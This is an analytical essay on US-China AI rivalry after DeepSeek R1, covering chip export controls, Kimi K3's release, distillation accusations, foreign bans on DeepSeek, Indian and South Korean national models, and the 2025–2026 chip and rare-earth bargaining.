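By January 2025 the United States had withheld its best AI chips from China for more than two years, yet DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, and some thought scarcity had helped by forcing Chinese engineers to be efficient. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that the controls would encourage Chinese chipmakers and shut American companies out of a large market. On this view, the United States should loosen the rules to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Nvidia would profit from that policy, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to look for independent evidence.

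Defenders of the controls replied that the restrictions had barely started to work, because DeepSeek had trained V3 and R1 on H800s bought before the United States restricted them. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and could take another year or two to have their full effect. Chinese companies can keep using old chips after a ban, but they fall further behind as American companies install newer ones. In their view, R1 resulted from the H800 loophole, and the United States should close the next loophole by restricting the H20.

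*DeepSeek*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds some merit in the claim that US export controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry, but rejects the claim that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips. The company's widely cited $5.6 million training cost left out hundreds of earlier experiments, and a developer with more chips can run more of them.

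The two sides were partly answering different questions. A more efficient method lets any developer do more with each chip. Suppose one country has 6,000 chips, another has 60,000, and training a certain dangerous model takes 10,000. The first country can't build it. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, the first country has the equivalent of 12,000 old chips and can build the model. But once the second country copies the method, it has the equivalent of 120,000, so it is still ten times ahead and the absolute gap has doubled. Controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a rival below a fixed level of capability for long. R1 was bad news for officials who wanted to hold a rival below such a level, and much less so for those who wanted to preserve a lead.

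DeepSeek had admitted before the controversy over R1 that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck, which supported the defenders' case. More efficient models did not reduce demand for chips either, because cheaper AI led people to use far more of it. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

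R1 could also justify building faster at home, since a rival that had caught up in mathematics might soon catch up in other areas. A stock analyst whom Meyer quoted expected more federal investment in AI research and infrastructure. Trager saw a reason to hesitate, because the extra spending needed to stay in front may not be worthwhile if a fast follower can reproduce most of the leader's gains for a tenth of the money. He thought nobody yet knew whether this was the case.

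In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised faster permits for data centers and power lines, fewer regulations and support for American open-weight models. It paired this support for building with a call for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Most of this would have happened without DeepSeek, since Trump had presented Stargate on 21 January and ordered the plan on 23 January, before his "wake-up call" speech on 27 January.

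The support for open-weight models looks more like imitation. OpenAI, which had kept its leading models closed, released open-weight reasoning models in August 2025, and Taboga counts such releases by American companies as part of the response to R1. But Google had offered its open-weight Gemma models since 2024, so here too DeepSeek probably strengthened an existing trend.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

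On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It came third on a widely used index that combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Share prices fell, as they had in January 2025, when a Chinese company also came close to the best American models.

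| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| American semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −35.1% |

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, collected these figures. He suggests that R1 made investors reconsider how many chips AI would need, while they saw Kimi K3 as one more strong competitor, which hurt other Chinese developers most. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas DeepSeek had charged less than 4 percent of OpenAI's price for o1. Running the whole index cost only 29 percent less with Kimi K3 than with Sol, because Kimi K3 used many more tokens. Taboga warns against reading too much into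 the falls, since investors were also reacting to company earnings, a wider drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

Sacks called the Chinese gains "concerning" and blamed American regulation, according to ANI's *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026). He had also blamed regulation after the release of R1, a much cheaper model that came out when American rules were different. Sacks seems to have wanted deregulation whatever Chinese developers did, like the officials Sagan describes who want a program and then find a threat to justify it.

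Kimi K3 came out 18 months after Bresnick said that the chip export controls might need another year or two, so it should be a better test of them than R1 was. It doesn't support the stronger hopes for the controls, because a Chinese developer was still close behind the leaders. But Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it couldn't meet demand. This would fit with the controls now limiting how many people a Chinese company could serve more than how good a model it could train. However, popular launches can also overwhelm companies with unrestricted access to chips, and Washington had by then allowed some chip sales to China again, so K3 is an imperfect test.

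### The distillation accusations

Another explanation for Kimi K3 is that Moonshot learned from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, mostly on coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks. Taboga notes that Kimi K3's best reported results were later in the same areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train the model.

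Taboga gives two reasons to doubt that distillation could explain everything. American companies now hide or summarize their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy. Copying also works badly on long tasks. If, for example, a model has a 1 percent chance of departing from its teacher's example at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure is about 10 percent over 10 steps and 63 percent over 100. A model trained only on its teacher's successes has not learned how to recover from its own mistakes.

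Kimi K3 did very well on long office tasks, coming second to Claude Fable 5 on one such test. If Taboga's argument is right, Moonshot must have done a good deal of its own training, whether or not it also copied. He does not think either point settles the question.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among them. The House committee had made a similar charge against DeepSeek in April 2025, and Anthropic had made its own five months before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so the agencies were not simply reacting to that release. The United States also gives up little by making an accusation. The accusation would become a policy of denying China American technology if the government punished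 the companies or American developers cut off their access. But a model's answers are much harder to keep from a rival than chips, because American companies sell them to customers all over the world.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson gave a fuller reply on 9 September, calling distillation a common and neutral technique and accusing Washington of double standards because some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

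That comparison is weaker than it sounds because DeepSeek gave everyone permission to distill R1, whereas Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies had used fraudulent accounts. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not address the accounts.

The ministry offered talks, noting that the two countries' presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies, a threat Beijing had not made over Stargate.

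## Other governments' responses to DeepSeek: bans and national models

On 17 February 2025, officials said that DeepSeek had paused downloads of its app in South Korea, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The same day, South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, announced that the country would acquire 10,000 advanced AI chips within the year. In January, India's technology minister had promised to host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers and to support an Indian competitor, yet the Czech cyber security agency lists India among the places that had acted against DeepSeek's products by April 2025.

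These policies conflict less than they appear to, because the restrictions applied to a service that sends whatever people type to computers in China, while the national programs aimed to develop the ability to build similar models at home.

### Who could no longer use DeepSeek

Outside the United States, where Texas and other states had banned DeepSeek from official devices, these were some of the main restrictions:

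| Government | Date | Legal basis | Who it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | EU data protection law | Everyone in Italy |
| Taiwan | By April 2025 | 2019 principles on products that endanger cyber security | Government bodies, public schools, state-owned companies, critical infrastructure |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Direction 001-2025, under federal security rules | Federal government systems and devices |
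| South Korea | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Recommendation from the data protection regulator | Anyone wanting to download the app |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Cyber Security Act | Operators of critical and other important information systems |

Italy issued the most far-reaching order. On 28 January 2025, its data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to EU data protection law. The authority disagreed, because people in Italy could still use the website. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of anyone in Italy, with immediate effect. A chatbot can hardly run user accounts without processing personal data, so the order amounted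 to a ban on the service in Italy. The authority's complaints included DeepSeek's storage of the data in China and a privacy policy that existed only in English.

South Korea's regulator recommended that DeepSeek suspend downloads, and the company agreed, Fortune (2025) reported. An inspection then found that DeepSeek had passed users' prompts to a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean and let users keep their data out of its training. Downloads resumed on 28 April, although the regulator had not yet verified whether the subsidiary had deleted the prompts, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The regulator let DeepSeek back in because the company had changed how it handled data, even though its model was no weaker than in February. This suggests that the suspension was not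 meant to hold back Chinese AI.

Australia's ban applied only to government entities, as SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices* explained. It was also fairly routine. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists a similar direction on TikTok from 2023 and another on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, issued 17 days after the one on DeepSeek. Taiwan likewise applied existing rules. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* cites the danger of data leaking across borders and DeepSeek's Chinese origin, but does not discuss the model's capabilities.

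The Czech agency, known as NÚKIB, gave the fullest reasons. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) cites a 2017 Chinese law that requires every organization to support the state's intelligence work. It also describes technical faults, such as an iPhone app that sent some data unencrypted and an unsecured database containing more than a million lines of chat histories, secret keys and other records. Organizations covered by the Cyber Security Act must rate the threat as "High" in their risk assessments and decide what to do about it, but the warning doesn't itself ban the products. The government separately banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration the day before NÚKIB published the warning, according to Radio Prague International's *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese company DeepSeek*.

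### Downloaded copies of the model

NÚKIB's warning exempts DeepSeek's open models if an organization runs them on its own computers and they cannot communicate with DeepSeek's servers. The Australian state of Victoria followed the federal ban with rules for its own agencies, and its *Administrative Guideline* makes much the same exception. Italy's order covers the service that DeepSeek operates, which people who run R1 on their own computers do not use.

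The exemption makes sense if the main danger is that data will reach China. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) wrote *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* at Britain's Alan Turing Institute within weeks of the release. The paper lists better privacy among the advantages of running the smaller versions locally. It also reports that the censorship seen in DeepSeek's chatbot seemed to be absent from local copies.

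I think the exemption is less safe on the second point than on the first. CrowdStrike's tests used a local copy of R1, and politically sensitive prompts still produced the security flaws, so cutting the connection to China doesn't prevent them. Victoria requires that the "entire codebase" be open to inspection, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters the way a programmer reads code.

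### Why the bans did not hold China back

Like the American device bans, removing the app from officials' phones in Australia or Taiwan does not reduce DeepSeek's access to the chips, electricity or engineers it needs for its next model, and it reduces the company's revenue very little.

Public bans could matter more, because a company can learn from the data in its users' conversations. Taboga counts this data among the assets that protect established AI companies, though he is unsure how long that advantage will last. If most large economies closed their markets to Chinese AI services, Chinese developers would lose revenue and much of this data, but nothing close to that happened. South Korea's suspension lasted ten weeks, and Taboga reports that use of Chinese models rose sharply in the 18 months after R1 came out.

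The bans were therefore protective, and those on official devices were too cheap to reveal much about how far governments feared a power shift.

### India's plan for its own model

On 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would build its own foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. He invited companies and researchers to submit proposals. He said at least six developers could build one, in four to six months at best and eight to ten months at most.

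The minister clearly had DeepSeek in mind when he said, as quoted in Daily Excelsior's *Global AI race*, that "algorithmic efficiency matters a lot" and could produce a model at much lower cost than the world had seen. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025) compares India's planned stock of 18,693 chips with DeepSeek's and calls it about nine times as large. This overstates India's advantage because it counts only the roughly 2,000 chips on which DeepSeek had trained its model, while DeepSeek's parent company had a supercomputer with 10,000. Also, only about 10,000 of India's chips were available at the time.

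Most of India's program predated R1. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025). Of this, 44 percent was for compute and 19 percent was for a center for developing Indian models and other AI research. In August 2024 the government asked companies to offer chips, and it opened their price bids on 22 January 2025, before the fall in Nvidia's shares made DeepSeek world news. The increase from the original target of 10,000 chips to 18,693 therefore can't have been a reaction to that news.

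The call for proposals and the deadline were new, and the program kept growing. By the end of May 2025 it had more than 34,000 chips and had selected three more start-ups to build models, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). BharatGen, a project led from the engineering institute IIT Bombay, had been granted 2.35 billion rupees by February 2025. It later received another 9.89 billion from the IndiaAI Mission, Business Today (2026) reported. DeepSeek may have caused some of this growth, but a program in its first year would be expected to grow anyway.

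The government gave several reasons for wanting an Indian model, none of which originated with DeepSeek. It wanted a model trained on Indian data that would work well in Indian languages. It also offered researchers computing time at under 100 rupees an hour per chip, less than half the usual international price, with a 40 percent subsidy. In parliament, a junior minister listed these projects as steps towards "sovereign" AI.

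The first large results came in February 2026, almost three months after the latest date the minister had given. The start-up Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, both trained in India, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026). BharatGen presented one with 17 billion. Sarvam later released both of its models as open-weight under a license that permits commercial use, CIOL reported. Its chief executive said the larger one was about a sixth the size of R1, which was then 13 months old, according to South First (2026).

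India's models are only partly independent. Sarvam trained on chips from the government program with technical help from Nvidia, and BharatGen also worked with Nvidia. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, find India stronger in data and compute than in control over models. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. In their formula, a country's control over its AI models depends partly on its data capacity multiplied by its compute capacity, each scored from 0 to 1. A country with 0.9 in compute and 0.1 in data gets 0.09 from this term, while one with 0.5 in each gets 0.25. Buying chips faster than a country can prepare data for them is therefore a poor route to independence. The formula is an assumption, not a measurement, but it gives a reason to be wary of chip counts as a sign of progress.

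### South Korea's chips and its model competition

South Korea had about 2,000 advanced AI chips at the end of 2023, according to IANS's *South Korea to secure 10,000 GPUs this year*. In February 2025, Choi promised 10,000 GPUs for a national AI computing center. He said competition was shifting "from battles between companies to a full-scale rivalry between national innovation ecosystems", according to techpartner.news' *South Korea aims to secure 10,000 GPUs for national AI computing centre*.

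The center was already planned, since Tech Monitor describes the purchase as a way to open it sooner. IANS cites Stargate, not DeepSeek, as an example of the competition South Korea faced. The purchase also does not look like a lesson drawn from R1, because a government impressed mainly by how few chips DeepSeek had used would not obviously buy five times as many as its country had.

In March 2025 the South Korean government added 8,000 chips to its plans, to arrive by mid-2026, according to W.Media's *South Korea aims to secure 18,000 GPUs* (2025). In October Nvidia (2025) announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its chips. The government would get over 50,000, divided between the national center and Korean cloud companies, and Samsung would get about as many.

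South Korea also runs a competition to produce a national model. The government gives chips to selected teams and eliminates some at each stage. In August 2026 it kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, and eliminated another start-up, Motif Technologies, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). It plans to choose the final two at the end of the year (Herald Economy's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026)).

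Motif objected to its elimination, with some reason. Its model had scored 47 on the index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 had scored 57 a month earlier (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But benchmarks counted for only 40 points out of 100, with experts awarding 35 and users 25 (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*), so a team could win even if another team's model came closer to the Chinese ones on benchmarks. The government evidently wanted a model that Koreans would use, as well as a good international ranking.

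### Does a cheap success invite imitation?

R1 might have encouraged other countries to build models by making the attempt look affordable. In a hypothetical case, a good national model would be worth $2 billion to a country, and an attempt to build one would cost $500 million and have a 20 percent chance of success. The expected return would be $400 million, less than the cost, so the government should stay out. If a foreign company then showed that an attempt might cost only $100 million, and published a method that raised the chance of success to 30 percent, the expected return would be $600 million, six times the new cost.

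The example leaves out the fact that anyone could download R1 for free. V should therefore count only the value a national model would add to what R1 already provides. With these numbers, the government should still not build its own model if R1 already provides more than five-sixths of the $2 billion. A cheap open-weight model therefore encourages imitation mainly in countries that want something it can't offer, such as better command of local languages or independence from China. India's decision to host DeepSeek while developing its own model fits this reasoning.

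Cost also matters more for models than for data centers. A country that spends 2 percent of what Stargate spends can get very roughly 2 percent of the compute, which is still useful, whereas a model that is 2 percent as good is useless. Stargate's price should therefore discourage governments from matching it but not from building smaller versions, as France did. A national model has a minimum cost, and R1 appeared to lower it a great deal. Taboga cites estimates of $79 million for the compute used to train GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. India's budget for its model center, about $230 million, would have paid for one Gemini 1.0 Ultra training run or about 40 runs at the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3.

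The dates support only a modest version of this argument. India's call for proposals came within days of the DeepSeek shock, and the minister used DeepSeek's efficiency to argue that the plan was realistic. But the government had set aside the money ten months earlier, when the best-known models still cost far more to train. Low cost can therefore explain the timing and confidence of the announcement, but not why India wanted a model in the first place. South Korea's chip purchases fit the argument less well, because they followed both R1 and Stargate and look more like a smaller version of Stargate than an attempt to build a low-cost model like R1.

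Researchers provided better evidence that R1's method was easy to copy. Mercer and colleagues describe a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that applied a similar method to a small open model five days after R1's release. Using 8,000 mathematics problems, the team raised the model's score on the AIME competition from 16.7 to 33.3 percent. That was still well below R1's 79.8 percent, and the team started from a model that someone else had trained. Some scientists thought similar methods had failed two years earlier because the underlying models were too weak. A government that wants to build its own model from scratch also has to pay for the underlying model, which was by far the larger part of DeepSeek's costs.

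The companies competing to build South Korea's national AI model have since found that keeping up is expensive. SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in the previous version and slightly more than R1. LG's Lim Woo-hyung said a much larger model was unavoidable because small ones could not close the gap with the world's leading companies, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. The science ministry has promised the remaining teams more chips and is discussing a new form of support.

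## Chips and rare earths: bargaining between the United States and China

India and South Korea built their national programs on Nvidia chips, but China could buy only those that Washington licensed, which were very few after the H20 rule of April 2025. In July 2025 Washington began to ease its restrictions. Over the next 17 months the two governments bargained over chips, minerals, tariffs and soybeans, and for much of that time Beijing turned away chips that Chinese companies had ordered.

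### What China was building

Ulanqab is a city in Inner Mongolia, less than two hours by train from Beijing, that used to be known as China's potato capital. By October 2026, one development zone there had 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 building workers, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). Companies had signed 109 projects in the zone, worth more than 700 billion yuan (about $104 billion), according to Zhang Yiyi's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing* (2026). Both articles come from state media, and companies don't always invest the full amount they sign for.

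Ulanqab's growth is part of "East Data, West Computing", a program the government launched in 2022 to move data centers from the crowded coast to inland regions with spare land and power. The state magazine Beijing Review calls this migration a "massive national strategy" (Zhang, 2026, *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart*). The program began well before Stargate. The data center company VNET scouted its Ulanqab site in 2022 and opened the first phase in October 2024.

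In June 2026, Prior (2026) reported a larger plan in *China Plans $300 Billion Data Center Blitz To Challenge U.S. Dominance*. China was preparing to spend nearly $300 billion over five years on a national network of data centers. The state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and link them into a single computing grid by 2028, and government bonds would provide much of the money. Prior names no document or official as his source, so the total should be read with some caution. It averages about $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of what America's biggest technology companies are spending in 2026, though Chinese companies' own spending would presumably add to it.

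Prior describes the plan's aim as closing the gap with the United States, so the plan is imitation in a broad sense. But it also extends a program that was already four years old, and it came 17 months after Stargate.

Electricity is not holding these projects back. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and People's Daily Online expects 9 billion in 2026. The 2026 forecast equals an average draw of about one gigawatt, slightly less than the 1.2 gigawatts planned for Stargate's Abilene site alone. A local official said that undeveloped wind and solar sites nearby could supply another 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Power costs as little as 0.35 yuan (5.2 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and the climate cools the servers for nearly ten months of the year. In the United States, by contrast, nearly half of the data centers planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellations,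 according to a Bloomberg report that Prior cites.

Cheap power is a smaller advantage than it seems, though. In the financial model that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy use, doubling the price of electricity costs an American data center less than opening a year late, because most of the capital goes to computing equipment. China's power supply mainly saves builders time, but only if they have chips to install.

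Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, about what one Nvidia H200 chip can do at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. If the regional figure uses the same precision, Inner Mongolia's data centers together had about as much computing power as 370,000 H200s. Nvidia was then holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

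Chinese data centers probably have other problems besides a shortage of good chips. Ulanqab had 720,000 server racks but only 460,000 in operation. The rest may have lacked chips or customers, or their installation may have been unfinished. Prior mentions analysts who found some Chinese data centers underused and hundreds of projects scrapped.

The limit on chips is also partly Beijing's choice. The $300 billion plan requires at least 80 percent of the underlying technology to come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, so the network can grow only as fast as those suppliers can deliver.

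### From the H20 to the truce

In July 2025, three months after halting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Trump administration assured the company that it could resume them (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the decision was connected to a deal for Chinese magnets. He also said that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The first reason would make the sale a concession, while the second would have been a reason to sell the chips even without a magnet deal.

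The magnets mattered because they contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), Chinese exporters have needed a license since April 2025 for each sale of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China introduced the licenses two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world and five days before Nvidia learned of the H20 rule. They were therefore a response to the tariffs, and only later became something to trade for chips.

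In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licenses, according to NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). China was not a party to this deal. The $8 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in a single quarter would have brought the government $1.2 billion. The payment did not make the chips less useful to a Chinese military laboratory.

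Beijing resisted the H20. In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors", hidden features that could give outsiders access to a chip, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). In August, the government told data centers to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers, according to Prior. It then barred the H20 and told companies to give preference to Huawei, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By November, state-funded projects could not use foreign AI chips, and those less than 30 percent complete reportedly had to remove any they had installed.

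In October 2025, China greatly widened its mineral controls, adding five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery technology and some industrial diamonds. For the first time, it also claimed authority over goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift points out that the United States had long used the same kind of rule for semiconductors.

These controls targeted AI more directly than any earlier Chinese measure. Exporters would need case-by-case approval for rare earths intended for making the most advanced chips or developing AI with military potential. The rules gave China a power to withhold supplies similar to Washington's. Chip factories need rare earths for their machinery, so China could have slowed the supply of chips to American data centers if it had applied the rules strictly enough.

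Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and China paused its October rare earth controls for a year, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also promised to buy American soybeans. The United States reduced its tariffs and suspended for a year a month-old rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted businesses.

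The October controls appear to have been a bargaining move. Beijing was willing to suspend them in exchange for lower tariffs and fewer blacklisted companies, so it can hardly have intended them mainly to hold back American AI. AI was a small part of the trade dispute, since the ownership rule was the only part of the truce that directly concerned technology, and it covered thousands of businesses in many industries.

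China kept the April licensing requirement in force. It was probably the more useful of China's two bargaining tools, because officials can speed up or slow down approvals without announcing a change of policy.

### The H200 offer

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, according to the forum post. It was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but Nvidia had not weakened it to satisfy export rules, as it had the H20.

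China made no public concession in return. Trump's announcement came more than five weeks after the meeting in South Korea. It might have been part of an understanding reached there, or a gesture to preserve the truce. The announced terms included only one payment, from Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen national security".

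The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced an almost automatic refusal with a review of each application. China could receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers bought, and Nvidia had to certify that enough remained for American buyers, according to Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (2026). An independent laboratory also had to test the chips.

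That last condition helped the government collect its share. The chips must enter the United States for the tests, and they incur a 25 percent tariff when they do, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why officials taxed an import instead.

By mid-January, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips, worth over $54 billion. But the Chinese government indicated that it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances", according to investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026). In early February, Çıtak (2026) reported that reviews in Washington and Beijing were still holding up sales.

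The United States moved first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. By May they had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the chips. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

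The first sizable deliveries arrived in the summer. China's economic planning agency had to approve every purchase, and it wanted companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, gives most of these figures:

| | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders, January 2026 | More than 2 million |
| Nvidia's stock, built largely for China, August 2026 | About 500,000 |
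| American allowance for each approved company | Up to 100,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | About 20,000 |

The 20,000 chips delivered were about 1 percent of those ordered. The orders imply an average price of about $27,000 a chip, so Washington's quarter share of the revenue from the delivered chips would be about $135 million. If Beijing had let companies buy everything they ordered, that share would have been $13.5 billion.

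### Summits and licenses in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced a Board of Trade, a plan to cut tariffs, an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, and a short extension of the truce, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The planned cuts cover about $30 billion of each country's imports and apply only to "non-strategic" goods, so they exclude advanced chips.

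Some of Washington's concessions consisted of not imposing new restrictions. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its export blacklist since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". A month earlier, two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that the department was holding off on blacklisting more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

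This is the best evidence that Washington traded away restrictions on Chinese AI. In April 2025 a congressional committee called DeepSeek a profound threat. A little over a year later, officials were leaving it off a list to protect a truce over tariffs and minerals. Kessler defended the department and said enforcing the existing list was important too.

China had only partly delivered its own concessions. At the time of the September summit, American officials said rare earth deliveries were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on other farm goods. The two sides extended the truce by only two months and left technology restrictions for later. They also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, and the White House said China would buy at least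 10 million tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

On 9 November China extended its pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027. A week later the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. The new rules also cover data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Renting had been an obvious way around the chip rules, since a developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in another country without importing any.

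The summit went ahead three days later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that major military actions should always involve a human decision, whatever AI systems recommend. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety but gave no details of the guardrails.

China did not retaliate by cutting off minerals. Later that month it extended a separate suspension of limits on American purchases of materials such as gallium and germanium until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Both materials are used in semiconductors. China had banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after an earlier round of American chip controls. That ban was a much more direct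 response to chip restrictions than anything China did in November 2026.

The reported terms of the truce and the three summits do not limit the number or size of data centers either country may build. Neither government seems to have asked for such a limit in public, though they may have raised it privately. The lack of a limit fits what Volpe's work on nuclear bargaining suggests for AI, that governments will trade access to chips more readily than restraint, which is hard to verify. The agreement on military decisions covers how armies use AI, which is even harder to verify, and does not restrict how much either country builds.

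### Why a buyer might refuse chips it needs

Chinese companies that needed to train models immediately wanted the best chips available, but the Chinese government also had to consider what domestic chipmakers would be able to produce in five years and what would happen if the United States stopped allowing chip sales.

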